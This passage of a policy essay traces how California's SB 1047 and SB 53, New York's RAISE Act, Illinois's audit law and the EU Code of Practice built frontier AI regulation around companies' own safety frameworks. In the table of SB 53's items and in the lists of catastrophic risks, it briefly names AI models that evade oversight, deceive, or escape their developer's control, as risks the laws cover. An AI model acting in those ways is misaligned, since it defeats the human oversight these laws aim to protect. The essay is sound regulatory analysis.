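The committee dropped "hazardous capability" mostly to tidy the drafting. The bill had alternated between that term and "critical harm", which it defined only by pointing to the definition of "hazardous capability". The committee also disliked the comparison with what people could do without the model. It said the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The amendments instead excluded harm from information that was already public.

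This removed the engineers' word, but developers still had to assess whether a model could cause or enable a catastrophe. In the enrolled bill, "hazardous" appears only in a passing reference to "hazardous misuse or misbehavior".

The committee gave no separate reason for weakening the duty to follow NIST. It listed "various language changes" and recorded Wiener's promise to bring the terminology "in line with industry standards" without changing the bill's overall effect. The June text left industry best practices off the list of things a developer had to consider, but by August the bill included them again, at the top of the list.

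### What the final text said about NIST

The enrolled bill, which the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, required both developers and the operators of very large computing clusters to consider guidance from NIST, its AI Safety Institute and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". A developer could presumably satisfy this duty by reading the guidance and recording why it had not followed it.

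The bill placed a stricter duty on the state. A California agency would write audit rules and guidance on preventing catastrophic harm, and both had to be consistent with what NIST and the institute had issued. So during the summer, NIST's guidance became advice for companies and a binding minimum for their regulator.

That minimum would have caused trouble if the bill had become law. The agency's first audit rules and guidance were due by 1 January 2027, so California officials would now be finishing rules that had to agree with the unfinished work of an institute the federal government has since renamed and given different priorities.

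The final text gave more weight to other developers' practices than the April version, which had included them only among the factors for model jury instructions. In a lawsuit, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could now consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. The bill called this comparison "relevant but not conclusive". It would have put a company with an unusually weak protocol at a disadvantage, but it would not have helped the public much if every protocol was weak.

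### Who asked for which change

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that the safety determination put developers in a "catch-22", since they could not test a model before training it and could not train it without the determination. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the bill did let developers train a model without the determination if they took precautions. The Assembly committee was more receptive and abolished the exemption that came with the determination, but it did so because it saw little sense in exempting some models from a law based on the idea that all models of this size were risky. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess the model's risks, which the coalition did not want.

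Open-source developers feared the bill would require them to be able to shut down copies of a model that other people had downloaded. The committee limited this duty to copies under the developer's control. In a letter to Wiener, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all support open AI development, made the wider complaint that the bill's wording was vague, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. They also expected the bill's computing thresholds to become obsolete.

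Some requests would have made the bill stricter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, supported the bill but wanted independent audits, saying that large companies "should not be grading their own homework". The Assembly committee added compulsory audits from 2028, and the final bill required them from 2026. The institute also wanted to remove the $500 million minimum for damage from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. The Legislature kept the minimum, but allowed either kind of harm to qualify if it caused mass casualties instead.

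Anthropic had the clearest influence on the August amendments. In a letter that July, it offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill and hold companies liable for actual catastrophes, with much less enforcement before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, the quality of a company's protocol would help determine whether the company had been careful enough. Wiener acknowledged accepting several of Anthropic's proposals, but not all. The amendments removed the Division and limited the heaviest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

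Anthropic therefore helped to replace a regulator's standards with the company's own protocol, but it did so late. The protocol had been in the bill since February, and the Assembly committee had deleted "hazardous capability" and "covered guidance" a month before Anthropic's letter.

### A law made of promises

Wiener mainly argued that the bill required little that was new. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, described it as a "light touch" measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The Senate Judiciary Committee supported this by quoting the companies' White House commitments of July 2023 and testimony to Congress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had called it vital for companies with the most powerful models to follow safety requirements, including tests before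 release. A campaign website for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, also pointed out that many frontier developers already tested for dangerous capabilities or were developing protocols.

This argument was clever because a company that rejected the bill seemed to admit that it had not meant its promises. It was also largely accurate about the tests, the protection of model weights and the protocol. In Seoul in May 2024, companies had even promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

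It was less accurate about the rest of the bill, which included fines that no company had promised to pay. The enrolled bill allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model trained from scratch, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also required developers to hire auditors every year, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and protect employees who reported dangers.

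The bill also changed who would judge the risk, which the Seoul promise had left to each company. Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and a court could disagree with the company about what was reasonable. A company could intend to keep its promise and still not want a court to interpret it.

Some companies had also promised more than others. Before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic's published policies matched far more of the British government's recommended practices than Meta's did. A law that measured developers against their competitors' best practices would have required much more change from Meta than from Anthropic. This was especially true of the bill's February version, which required developers to implement such practices, not just consider them.

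Meta had a further reason to object, because it published its models' weights and the bill made the original developer partly responsible for modified copies. A company that sells access through its own website can control such copies far more easily. IAPP lists Meta among the bill's major detractors. Google also sent Wiener a letter raising concerns.

OpenAI announced its opposition in a letter on 21 August. It argued that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier models, and that a separate Californian law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised the bill's requirements and had already committed to the kind of tests it required. That earlier commitment did not really answer OpenAI's argument, which was about which government should make the law.

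On the same day, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic was not certain. It liked the requirement that companies adopt a protocol and be honest about it, and was content for the state to enforce the protocol as long as companies chose the details, as the bill allowed. Some competitors had no such protocol, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about the one it had.

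### Industry influence

The record of SB 1047 mostly shows AI companies' trade associations trying to stop the bill. This is some evidence that the companies did not press legislators to use their vocabulary, since the record should show it if they had. Neither committee's list of registered supporters and opponents included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The opponents included TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent technology companies.

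These groups did not defend the developers' way of describing risk. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that "hazardous capability" was a novel concept and preferred to wait for NIST's institute. The Chamber of Progress called the bill's catastrophes "speculative fiction". The Senate committee found this hard to reconcile with public warnings from industry leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

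The developers' concepts came into the bill through its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, none of which is an AI company. The first belongs to the organisation that published the statement on extinction. The sponsors wanted binding rules on catastrophic risk, and the companies' published practices gave them a persuasive argument that such rules were feasible. They used the companies' wording to argue against companies that did not want a law.

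Industry influence is more convincing as an explanation of how the bill became weaker. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. They mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and information management in nine.

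SB 1047 offers an example of each channel. The letters and testimony were advocacy. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) described how opponents had misrepresented how certain of safety a developer had to be, what perjury meant, what the shutdown duty covered and which developers the bill affected. This might count as the management of information, although some of these opponents may have misunderstood a bill that changed many times.

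Agenda-setting is the channel of influence that matters most for vocabulary, and the hardest to observe. On this view, companies can shape a law that they oppose. By February 2024 they had already published policies, and the White House and the British government had treated those policies as the natural starting point. Nobody needed to lobby Wiener to mention safety protocols and capability tests, because everyone was already discussing those practices.

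I find this plausible, but the study cannot confirm it. Wei and colleagues collected a small group of experts' opinions about influence on US policy in general, and did not measure what changed any particular bill. The account is also hard to disprove, since an industry could be setting the agenda whether it supports a law, opposes it or says nothing. And ARC, the nonprofit behind the first scaling policies, advised both Anthropic and Wiener's office in 2023, so some of what looks like the industry's agenda came from people who wanted to restrain the industry.

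### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 over concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict rules on large models even for basic tasks, while ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, an online summary of the bill, describes this as a preference for regulating deployment risks rather than model size.

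The governor accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing, but wanted it to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do. As an example of a better approach, he mentioned the guidance on national security risks that NIST's AI Safety Institute was developing.

Trade associations had already made all of these arguments. In April, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had warned that smaller models could be more dangerous than large ones and had asked California to wait for the institute. In June, it had complained that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". This does not prove that lobbying caused the veto, since academics and open-source developers had raised similar objections and Newsom could have reached the same view on his own. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, nevertheless blamed the "deep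 pocketed tech industry" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Wiener complained there that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. He added that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Newsom had asked a group of academics to advise the state on AI safety, and Wiener promised to work with them on the next attempt, which became SB 53.

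## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws: the company framework as a legal duty

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, but it does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of the same text.

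The Legislature explained in the act's findings why it built SB 53 around company frameworks. The findings, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, say that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers reported too little. The findings treat the frameworks as existing practice that the law would make compulsory, and do not compare them with NIST's or ISO's documents.

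### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to advise the state. Their group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers rely on the companies' expertise but make sure that outsiders can check their claims.

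They drew the second half of this slogan from history. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies had known more about climate change than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of similar motives, and noted that many had published frameworks with thresholds that would trigger safety measures. They added that it was too early to know whether real accountability would follow.

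The companies' terms also reached legislators through the report's evidence. To show that models had become more dangerous since the veto, Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on the companies' ratings of their own models, made on the companies' own scales. OpenAI had rated its risks "Medium" in three areas. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

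The working group wanted companies to disclose more than SB 53 required. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists the areas the group chose, including how developers obtain their training data and what effects their models have after release. SB 53 doesn't require a company's framework to cover either. The group also recommended transparency about the safety cases developers use to justify their decisions. An Assembly committee quoted that passage with approval in its analysis of SB 53, but the bill never required a safety case.

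### From protocol to framework

Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law on 7 July 2025, three weeks after the report. The law would require the largest developers to publish a "secure development framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, along with a summary of their tests for each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal.

Two days later Wiener expanded SB 53, which had covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to require large developers to publish safety and security protocols. His staff are very unlikely to have based this on Anthropic's proposal, because they had only two days and "safety and security protocol" was already SB 1047's term. But the proposal and the bill had so much in common that Anthropic, which later supported the bill, was in effect asking for the law California was already drafting.

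The July version also required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, records that the Legislature dropped this duty "to address opposition concerns". The Legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of disclosing these risks publicly as the earlier text had required. The committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53*, had called the bill "narrower" than SB 1047 and "light-touch", but the September analysis called it "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

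The same amendments replaced the safety and security protocol with the "frontier AI framework". Meta had published a policy with that title in February, though there is no evidence that the drafters took the name from Meta. The amendments also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk".

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill, and three other business associations would support it only with further changes. The concessions that opponents won on audits, fines and coverage are stronger evidence of industry influence than anything in the early history of SB 1047. However, the company framework was already at the centre of the bill when they won those concessions.

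### The ten items

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. The table gives the closest source for each.

| The framework must describe | Closest source | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer incorporates outside standards and best practices | Standards | SB 1047 required developers to "consider" them |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Company frameworks | The central idea of the scaling policies, including the use of several tiers |
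| Safeguards based on the results of those assessments | Company frameworks | METR's "protections"; ISO's "risk treatment" is similar but not tied to capabilities |
| A review before release or extensive internal use | Company frameworks | Companies tie this decision to their thresholds; NIST's "go/no-go" decision is similar |
| The use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Mixed | METR wanted outside checks, which are also normal in auditing and engineering |
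| How the developer updates the framework | Mixed | ISO/IEC 42001 requires management reviews; companies were already revising their policies |
| Security for unreleased model weights | Company frameworks | Part of the White House commitments and the first scaling policies |
| The response to critical safety incidents | Elsewhere | The California Report recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine |
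| Internal governance | Standards | Close to NIST's Govern function and to a management system |
| Risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight | Mixed | METR's 2023 proposal covered internal use; the California Report stressed deceptive models |

Only four of the ten items come mainly from company frameworks. But the thresholds, the safeguards and the review before release form a single procedure, and most of the other items concern how a company runs it. The law would work much as it does now without the item on standards, but if the thresholds were removed, a developer would still have to explain how it responds to assessments that the law no longer mentioned.

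SB 53 does use a little of NIST's wording, the phrase "an engineered or machine-based system," which it kept from SB 1047's definition of AI.

### Who sets the threshold

The law itself defines the catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

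- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The law requires the developer to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify abilities that would create such a risk, but it does not specify those abilities. For biological weapons, one company could set its threshold at the point where a model helps a novice significantly more than a search engine would. Another could set it at the point where the model guides novices through the whole process. Both could comply, though the second would act much later.

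SB 1047's first version defined the hazardous capability in law and required developers to rule it out. SB 53 still defines the harm in law but lets the company decide when a model comes too close to it.

The clause on standards is equally open about what a company must do. A framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the act doesn't name NIST, ISO or any document. The Assembly committee explained that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could presumably comply by writing that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001 and found little in it about frontier models.

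This avoids SB 1047's problem with guidance that nobody had written yet, but it makes the clause slightly circular. The Legislature had found company frameworks to be an industry best practice, so a developer could claim to incorporate best practice by copying another developer's framework.

Outside standards matter more in SB 53's definitions than in its provisions on safeguards. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, taking into account "widely accepted national and international standards." A future standard could therefore affect which companies need a framework without affecting what the framework has to achieve.

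### What the attorney general can enforce

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. A developer can break the law in several ways:

- by failing to publish a framework that covers the ten items, or a report on a new model;
- by failing to comply with its own framework;
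- by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance;
- by failing to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days.

If a company's framework promises that outside experts will test the biological safeguards before each release, and the company skips the test for one model, it violates the law even if nobody is harmed. Announcing that it followed its framework would probably be a second violation. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

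Suppose the framework says that stronger safeguards will apply once a model can "meaningfully" help novices. The company finds in testing that its model helps some novices a little, and decides that this is not meaningful. The attorney general would have to prove that the company had misinterpreted its own vague wording. OpenAI's threshold has the same ambiguity.

SB 53 requires a company to set a threshold but provides no test of whether it is low enough, so the attorney general has no obvious claim against a company whose threshold is too high for any of its models ever to reach. A precise promise is therefore riskier for a company than a vague one, an incentive that conflicts with the law's aim of transparency. Public criticism may counter that incentive, because rivals and researchers can now compare every large developer's framework.

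*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stressed that SB 53's disclosures are public, while those under the EU's AI Act go privately to a government agency. It also revived the argument he had made for SB 1047, that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The description fitted SB 53 better, because the bill had far smaller fines and no "unreasonable risk" test for a court to apply. The release also quoted Jessica Newman, who had worked on the main alternative as a co-author of the Berkeley profile that adapted NIST's framework to general-purpose models. She praised the bill for building on the companies' commitments.

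### New York replaces its own text

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first used the vocabulary of SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, the bill as introduced, required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By then, an amendment had removed a duty to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

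Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the agreed changes on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

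The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the article that the legislature had passed with one based on SB 53. The new article drops the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases and turns the protocol into a frontier AI framework, with California's ten items in the same order. New York added the words "in detail" to the requirement that developers describe how they handle each item. This addresses a small part of Hochul's complaint, but developers still choose their own thresholds.

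New York's legislators started from a different model of regulation, but in the final act they copied even California's explanation for adopting the companies' documents. The act's findings repeat California's sentence about industry best practice almost word for word, with "reporting" changed to "providing information".

This is the clearest support in any of the cases for the first-draft explanation. Once California had a finished statute, another state could save time and spare developers a second set of duties by using the same words. The California Report had recommended harmony between states for this reason and warned that early policy choices tend to persist. In his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for policies "beyond our borders".

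Convenience was one reason for the changes, but Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that they also followed pressure from the technology industry, and that sponsors who wanted stronger rules resisted that pressure. California's text appealed to the industry partly because opponents in California had already weakened it, so New York's legislators inherited the results of another state's negotiation.

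In return, they got an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will administer the law, and large developers will pay for it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make rules as broad. California gave its Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, mainly to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. If New York's department used its powers to explain what "in detail" means, it might impose some of the discipline of a standard without the legislature having to name one.

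### Illinois brings back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require yearly outside audits. It describes the act as part of a growing "patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that all three states use the same "core regulatory template".

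The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* draws on both the California and New York laws. It takes the ten items that a company's framework must cover from California, and omits the phrase "in detail" that appears in New York's law. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's, as do the penalties in an earlier version of the Illinois bill.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
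|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

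The Illinois auditor must have experience with experts on frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy. A developer that does not arrange an audit faces a penalty under the earlier text.

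The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's duties on frameworks and disclosure, including the duty to follow its framework. In the case of the novice and the biological weapon, an auditor could find that the company had not run a promised test, or that the person responsible for safety had no authority to delay a release. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the threshold was low enough or whether the model was safe.

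The Illinois audit therefore resembles an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, which also examines how an organisation behaves. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and requires a detailed assessment of the developer's "internal controls", a term from accounting. Illinois thus uses an older profession's methods to check a document whose contents come from AI companies. California could have done the same, so it is hard to argue that audits were technically unsuitable for frontier developers.

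Illinois also protected its audit requirement against weaker federal rules. Under the earlier text, a developer may comply with a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law requires equivalent audits.

The three states' laws also affect users elsewhere because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. An audit done for Illinois will therefore cover many of the same safeguards that protect users in Texas or Florida. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies affected.

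### Why a legislature asks for a plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described this type of law in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguished three points at which a government can intervene. It can require a particular technology or action, such as a filter on a chimney. It can set a result, such as a limit on the chimney's pollution, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Or it can require the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

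Requiring a particular technology works best when firms are similar and the regulator knows which technology is effective. Requiring a result works best when the regulator can measure it at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argued that requiring a plan makes most sense when neither condition holds. The firm knows more about its operations than the regulator does, so the law makes the firm use that knowledge for a public purpose.

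Frontier AI fits much of this description. Developers know far more about their models than a state agency does, and safeguards change quickly. The most important result, the absence of a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack might mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried. Frontier AI fits less well in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers and their products are fairly similar. A regulator with enough experts could study all of them.

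The theory explains why a legislature would ask for a plan, but not why the plan should use the companies' vocabulary. One of Coglianese and Lazer's examples came from food safety, where the law uses engineers' terms. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a food company identifies how its product could become dangerous and the steps where it can prevent this. It then sets limits, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it keeps to them. A state could have asked AI developers for a similar hazard analysis and still left the details to them.

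When the US Department of Agriculture introduced this system for meat and poultry in 1996, it also set limits for salmonella and tested products against them, so a company with a well-written plan could still fail. SB 53 has no equivalent, since no state agency tests models and each developer sets the limits in its own plan. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supported SB 53, complained in Wiener's press release that AI companies had fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, which is still true of government limits and testing.

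Coglianese and Lazer recognised that a firm's private interests may differ from the public's. A food company loses customers if its products make people ill, so it has its own reason to plan well. An AI developer also suffers if its model contributes to a disaster, but it could never pay for damage on the largest scale, and it gains immediately from releasing a model before its rivals. The more a firm's interests differ from the public's, the more its plan needs independent checking.

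### Promises and evidence

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, has criticised SB 53 for holding companies only to promises they have made themselves. A careful company therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one, and the public gets no minimum level of safety.

The fullest recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out SB 53 that Scott Singer, also a lead writer of the California Report, led for the Carnegie Endowment. *Trust but Verify* warns that governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave society exposed. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence, since companies have to disclose their practices and report incidents, and legislators can use the results to write better laws. It acknowledges that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that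 California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

On this view, the lack of a minimum is a reason to pass further laws, not a defect in the first one. The argument has some force, because before 2026 a company could ignore its own policy without legal consequences, and several of the companies that made the Seoul commitments had never published one. SB 53 now requires every large developer it covers to publish a policy and follow it.

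But the "trust but verify" defence depends on verification, and the Legislature had removed the audit. The remaining checks are a ban on false statements, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports, and confidential summaries of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Except after an incident, these are more likely to reveal that a company broke a promise than that the promise was inadequate. Most incidents count under SB 53 only once they have caused harm.

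The Carnegie report discloses close ties between this policy community and the organisations it writes about. After finishing their work on the report, Cuéllar, a co-author who also co-led the California Report, moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, moved to OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The co-authors also include Marta Ziosi and Kevin Wei, who led the Oxford comparison of company frameworks with standards and the study of regulatory capture.

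These job moves help to explain why the same terms appear in company policies, research and law. Relatively few people understand frontier AI well enough to write about all three, and they often move between these fields. The moves do not show that anyone adjusted the advice to please a future employer.

### The frameworks change

The value of requiring a company to follow its own framework depends on what the framework contains, and the company can rewrite it. SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change may weaken the framework, and the attorney general cannot reject the justification.

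In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In February 2026 it issued the third version of the scaling policy, which dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument closely resembles the exception that Campos had attacked in 2023 as the "white knight clause".

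Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it only recommends to the whole industry, and it publishes more about its plans and risk assessments. The new policy is arguably more honest, since a promise to stop unilaterally may never have been very credible. But in 2023 that promise distinguished a scaling policy from an ordinary list of precautions.

SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from making the change. If the scaling policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic would only have had to publish the revision with an explanation. Because Anthropic had a separate compliance document, even that duty probably did not apply to the scaling policy. The law's ban on misleading statements still applies, because it covers any claim a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. Anthropic therefore could not lawfully advertise a pause it no longer intended to make.

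OpenAI added similar flexibility to its framework in April 2025, before the law existed. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI could lower a safeguard and still comply with the framework.

When the Legislature called these frameworks a best practice, their most important feature was a commitment to stop. The law required companies to have a framework but didn't require that commitment, so the legal duty can weaken as companies weaken their frameworks. Illinois's audits won't correct this, because when they begin in 2028, auditors will compare each developer's conduct with whatever framework it has in force by then.

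## The European Code of Practice: written while the standards were late

Of all legislatures, the European Union's seemed the most likely to prefer standards to company frameworks, because EU product laws since 1985 have usually stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a harmonised standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities treat its product as complying with the law.

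The AI Act of 2024 uses this procedure for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, education and the workplace. Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act also lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. A code is weaker than a standard because, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out, it gives no presumption of conformity. Providers may also ignore the code and show compliance in another way.

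The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who wrote the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

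### Two timetables

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that standards due in August 2025 would not be ready until 2026. In October 2025, the two bodies adopted what they called exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

| Period | Code of practice | Standards for high-risk systems |
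|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The EU is still negotiating the AI Act | In May, the Commission asks for standards |
| 2024 | Drafting begins in September; the first draft appears in November | JTC 21 works on several dozen documents |
| January to June 2025 | The third draft appears in March; the drafters miss a deadline in May | A Commission review in February finds problems with the drafts' detail, structure and scope |
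| July to December 2025 | The final text appears on 10 July; providers' duties begin on 2 August | CEN and CENELEC aim to finish by the end of 2026 |
| 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August | The EU postpones the duties that the standards support |

The code took ten months, while the standards will have taken more than three and a half years even if CEN and CENELEC meet their latest target. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, attributed the delay partly to the size of the task and partly to disputes over working methods and participation. Hundreds of experts had to choose between finishing in time and reaching a broad consensus.

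Legislators wrote the code into the Act before JTC 21 missed its deadline, so the late standards don't explain why the EU turned to a code. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC also covers only high-risk systems, so the two bodies could have delivered everything on time without producing a standard for frontier models.

Providers of high-risk AI systems were due to meet the main requirements in August 2026. With the standards still unfinished, the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duties for frontier models began on schedule, three weeks after the code appeared. So the EU delayed the law where it had neither a standard nor a substitute. The lack of standards explains why frontier models needed some other document, but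 not why that document should resemble a company's safety framework.

### Inside the Safety and Security chapter

Only one of the code's three chapters, the one on safety and security, is specific to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The first is to write, follow and update a "Safety and Security Framework". A company must send this framework unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

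Consider again the model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. A company that has signed the code would go through these steps before releasing it:

1. **Identify the risk.** The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also search for others, such as risks to fundamental rights or public health, and write scenarios for each.
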